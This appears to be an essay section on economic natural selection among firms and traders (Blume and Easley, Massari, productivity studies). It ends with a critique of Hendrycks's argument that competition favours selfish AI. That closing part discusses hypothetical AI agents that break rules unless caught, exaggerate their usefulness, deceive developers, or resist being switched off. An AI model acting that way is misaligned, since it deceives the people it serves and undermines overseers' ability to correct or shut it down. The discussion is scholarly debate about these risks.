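Uncertainty is another problem because a firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends will almost certainly fail eventually, as Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999. Such a firm pays out everything above a certain reserve, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. For example, if the reserve covers two bad years in a row, one good year restores it, and each year has a one in four chance of being bad, the firm will last 84 years on average. A more cautious firm, which keeps adding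 to its reserve, has a chance of surviving forever, though the expected value of its dividends is lower.

Tjalling Koopmans made a more general objection in 1957. He argued that if selection is the reason for believing in profit maximization, economists should build their models on selection itself and see what follows.

### Firms that grow out of their own profits

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, did what Koopmans had asked. In their first model, nobody can borrow. Each firm has one owner, who spends part of its revenue and uses the rest to buy next year's inputs. If two owners are equally patient and one firm maximizes profit while the other keeps earning a lower return, the second firm's share of the capital shrinks toward zero. Friedman was right in this case, but an impatient owner spends more of the revenue, so a profit-maximizing firm can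 lose to a less profitable one whose owner is more patient.

Friedman's argument also needs a further step, that an economy shaped by selection ends up where standard theory says an economy of profit maximizers should be. That step can fail even if every firm maximizes profit, because prices change as firms grow. In one example, firm 1 makes mostly good x and firm 2 makes mostly good y, from the same input. Consumers want the two goods together, as they want left and right shoes, and the value they get is

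$$(x^r + y^r)^{1/r}$$

where a more negative $r$ means that one good is a poorer substitute for the other. If $R$ is firm 1's share of the capital, its share in the next period is

$$R_{\text{next}} = R\cdot\frac{x^{r-1} + 0.1\,y^{r-1}}{x^r + y^r}$$

The fraction is firm 1's return. It falls as $x$ becomes plentiful, because the price of x drops. When $r$ is above −1.49, the shares settle at the efficient level. When it is lower, they overshoot. With $r = -2$, the formula produces an endless alternation:

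| | Firm 1's share of capital | Output of x | Output of y | Value to consumers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient level | 54% | 0.54 | 0.52 | 100% |
| One period | 36% | 0.36 | 0.68 | 85% |
| The next period | 79% | 0.79 | 0.29 | 73% |

When firm 1 is small, x is scarce and expensive, so firm 1 makes a large profit and expands too far. The glut then causes a loss. When $r$ is even lower, the shares move chaotically.

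The efficient firms can even disappear. Blume and Easley add two firms whose technologies are inferior, in that firms 1 and 2 could together produce more of both goods from the same input. When consumers need the goods in nearly fixed proportions, only the two inferior firms survive. Each makes a more even mix of x and y, so its returns vary less. This helps because a firm that loses half its capital has to double what remains to recover. An entrepreneur who brings one of the better technologies into an economy of inferior firms, starting with a third of all the capital, loses that capital. But if the two efficient firms merged, so that a single owner divided the capital between them, the merged firm would drive out the others.

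The result resembles the conflict between the rows of Birch's table. Among firms with the same technology, selection favours those that make the best choices given current prices, just as natural selection favours best replies when fitness depends on what others do. This doesn't mean that the economy as a whole does well.

### Investors and traders

A defender of Friedman could answer that investors would notice the cycle and move their money in time. This is true if all investors forecast correctly, but then nobody ever funds a bad firm, so there are none for selection to eliminate. If some investors are mistaken, the survival of bad firms depends on whether those investors lose their money.

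Capital markets might not remove bad firms. In another of Blume and Easley's examples, one investor always puts an eighth of his wealth into a firm whose technology produces only 80% as much as an available alternative. A second, rational investor expects the prices that would hold if everyone were rational. He takes over only if he starts with more than 99.94% of the wealth. Otherwise his share stays between about 38% and 71%, and the bad firm keeps receiving money. The rational investor does badly because his forecasts are wrong while the first investor still affects prices. The example uses a carefully chosen investment rule, and with other rules the rational investor wins from any starting point. It refutes the claim that capital markets must remove bad firms, but it doesn't show how often they fail to.

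Selection among traders is easier to analyse when markets are complete, meaning that people can bet on every possible event. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show that survival then depends only on the accuracy of a trader's beliefs and on patience, provided that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. Patience enters as a discount factor $\beta$, the weight a trader gives to next period's satisfaction relative to this period's. If the same chances apply every period, each trader has a survival index:

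$$s = \ln\beta - \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{b_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the true probability of outcome $k$ and $b_k$ is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum is zero for correct beliefs and positive for any others. A trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses everything.

Suppose an asset pays off with a true probability of 0.6. Ann believes 0.6 and Bob believes 0.5. Both have logarithmic utility, which leads them to divide their bets in proportion to their beliefs. Ann's wealth relative to Bob's rises by a factor of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, when the asset pays and falls by a factor of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, when it doesn't. On average, the logarithm of the ratio changes by

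$$0.6\ln 1.2 + 0.4\ln 0.8 \approx 0.020$$

per period. If the two are equally patient, Ann ends up with nearly all the wealth.

But suppose Ann's discount factor is 0.95 and Bob's is 0.98. Bob then saves more each period, which is worth ln(0.98/0.95), or about 0.031.

| | Belief | Discount factor | Loss from inaccuracy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.051 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.020 | −0.040 |

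Bob survives and Ann doesn't. A contract that pays £1 when the asset pays off, and should cost 60p, ends up costing 50p, because only Bob's opinion still affects the price. This takes a long time. If they start with equal wealth, Ann still has about a 30% chance of being richer than Bob after 100 periods, and about a 4% chance after 1,000.

With incomplete markets, accuracy may not help even when traders are equally patient. In an example from Blume and Easley's 2008 survey, an optimist believes an asset triples an investment when it only doubles it, and therefore saves more. A trader who knows the truth could profit by betting against this mistake, but the market offers no such bet. The accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from half to less than 2% in ten periods.

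Prices can also be correct after the accurate traders have lost all their wealth. In *Market selection in large economies*, Massari (2019) considers draws from an urn whose contents change over time. One group of traders can see inside the urn. Each trader in a second, very large group has a fixed belief about the chance of drawing a red ball, and together their beliefs cover every possible value. These beliefs are all wrong because the chance keeps changing, but one of them will match whatever share of red balls the draws settle on. If the traders' preferences make them save more when they expect higher returns, the second group ends up with all the wealth, and most of it goes to the traders who happened to guess that share. Prices still become correct because the group's errors cancel out. An observer who saw only the prices could wrongly conclude that the market had selected for knowledge.

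### Unproductive firms that survive

Firms that make the same product differ widely in productivity, which suggests that competition doesn't quickly remove inferior ones. Chad Syverson calculated from 1977 data that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found ratios above five in China and India. A plant that is more productive than its rivals this year is also usually more productive next year.

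Some of the gap may reflect measurement errors or differences in quality. But selection acts on profit, and productivity is only one source of profit. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson reported in 2008 that even among American plants making simple products such as concrete and cardboard boxes, survival depended heavily on demand as well as on productivity. A plant with loyal customers nearby can stay open despite wasting materials.

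An experiment in India bears on Winter's objection. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave some large textile firms free advice on standard practices, such as recording defects and keeping track of stock. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. The practices were common elsewhere, but the firms hadn't copied them, mainly because managers hadn't heard of them or doubted they would be profitable. About eight years later, the plants had dropped roughly half the practices they had adopted. Firms can therefore fail to copy profitable practices, or drop them after adopting them.

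### Will competition favour selfish AI?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies selection to AI systems themselves. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps a system or its design to spread at the expense of humans, whether or not the system intends this. The argument is roughly:

1. AI systems vary, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some designs spread faster than others.
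2. Natural selection therefore acts on AI systems.
3. Competition between companies and between countries weakens deliberate efforts at safety, so selection may have a dominant influence.
4. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
5. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish.

Hendrycks imagines companies giving similar agents different rules. One agent must never break the law, while another need only avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options and will sometimes make more money, so other companies copy it. Similarly, users may keep a system that merely seems helpful, or one that has become too awkward to switch off. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and describes a "survival of the most addictive" among technologies.

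The first premise is so easy to satisfy that it establishes little. Dairy cows meet all its conditions, and so would AI systems that were becoming safer every year. Hendrycks rightly uses the Price equation to show that selection needn't involve genes, but the equation alone isn't enough to predict which traits will spread. In Hendrycks's own example, Internet Explorer lost its users to faster and more reliable browsers, so the market selected for something harmless.

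Anyone making this argument must also specify what varies. A million copies of one model are nearly identical, so selection among them could change little. Selection could also act on differently trained versions, on products or on whole companies, and it may favour different traits in each case. In mice, selection among sperm favours the t-haplotype even though it harms the mice that carry it. Likewise, an agent that resists being switched off might outlast other agents within a company and still ruin the company. Hendrycks's examples include traits that help a system's owner and traits that help the system against its owner, but competition between companies directly rewards only those that help the owner.

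Copying raises Winter's objection again. Hendrycks says that selection requires only some similarity between successive systems, and that reused code, data and training methods provide it. But a selfish trait spreads only if successors inherit that particular trait. Suppose agents that exaggerate their usefulness gain 1.2 users for every one that honest agents gain. If every new version keeps the trait, exaggerators grow from half of the population to 86% in ten generations. If developers remove the trait from more than one in six new versions, and it doesn't arise again, it dies out. A trait that deceives users may also deceive developers, who would then remove it less often.

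In the best-known reply, *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that AI development is closer to domestication than to evolution in the wild. People choose which systems to build and buy, they can look ahead, and they may want obedient systems, as breeders wanted docile dogs. Boudry and Friederich conclude that even ruthless competition between companies needn't favour selfishness, though they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

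This reply is convincing for harms that buyers can see and would suffer themselves, but weaker for other harms. A company may prefer an agent that profits by breaking rules if the harm falls on strangers, and breeders who chose the best-laying hens unintentionally bred bullies. Hendrycks also expects people to hand over more decisions as AI systems improve, including decisions about the next generation of systems. The people Boudry and Friederich describe would then no longer be doing the selecting.

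The research on firms weakens Hendrycks's third premise without refuting it. He argues that even if some developers build altruistic systems, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. Yet less productive firms often survive for years, and a company with loyal customers or patient investors could afford some extra caution. How much depends on what the caution costs and whether its rivals have to pay for it too. If the law makes every company pay for the harm its systems do, breaking rules becomes less profitable and competition favours more careful designs.
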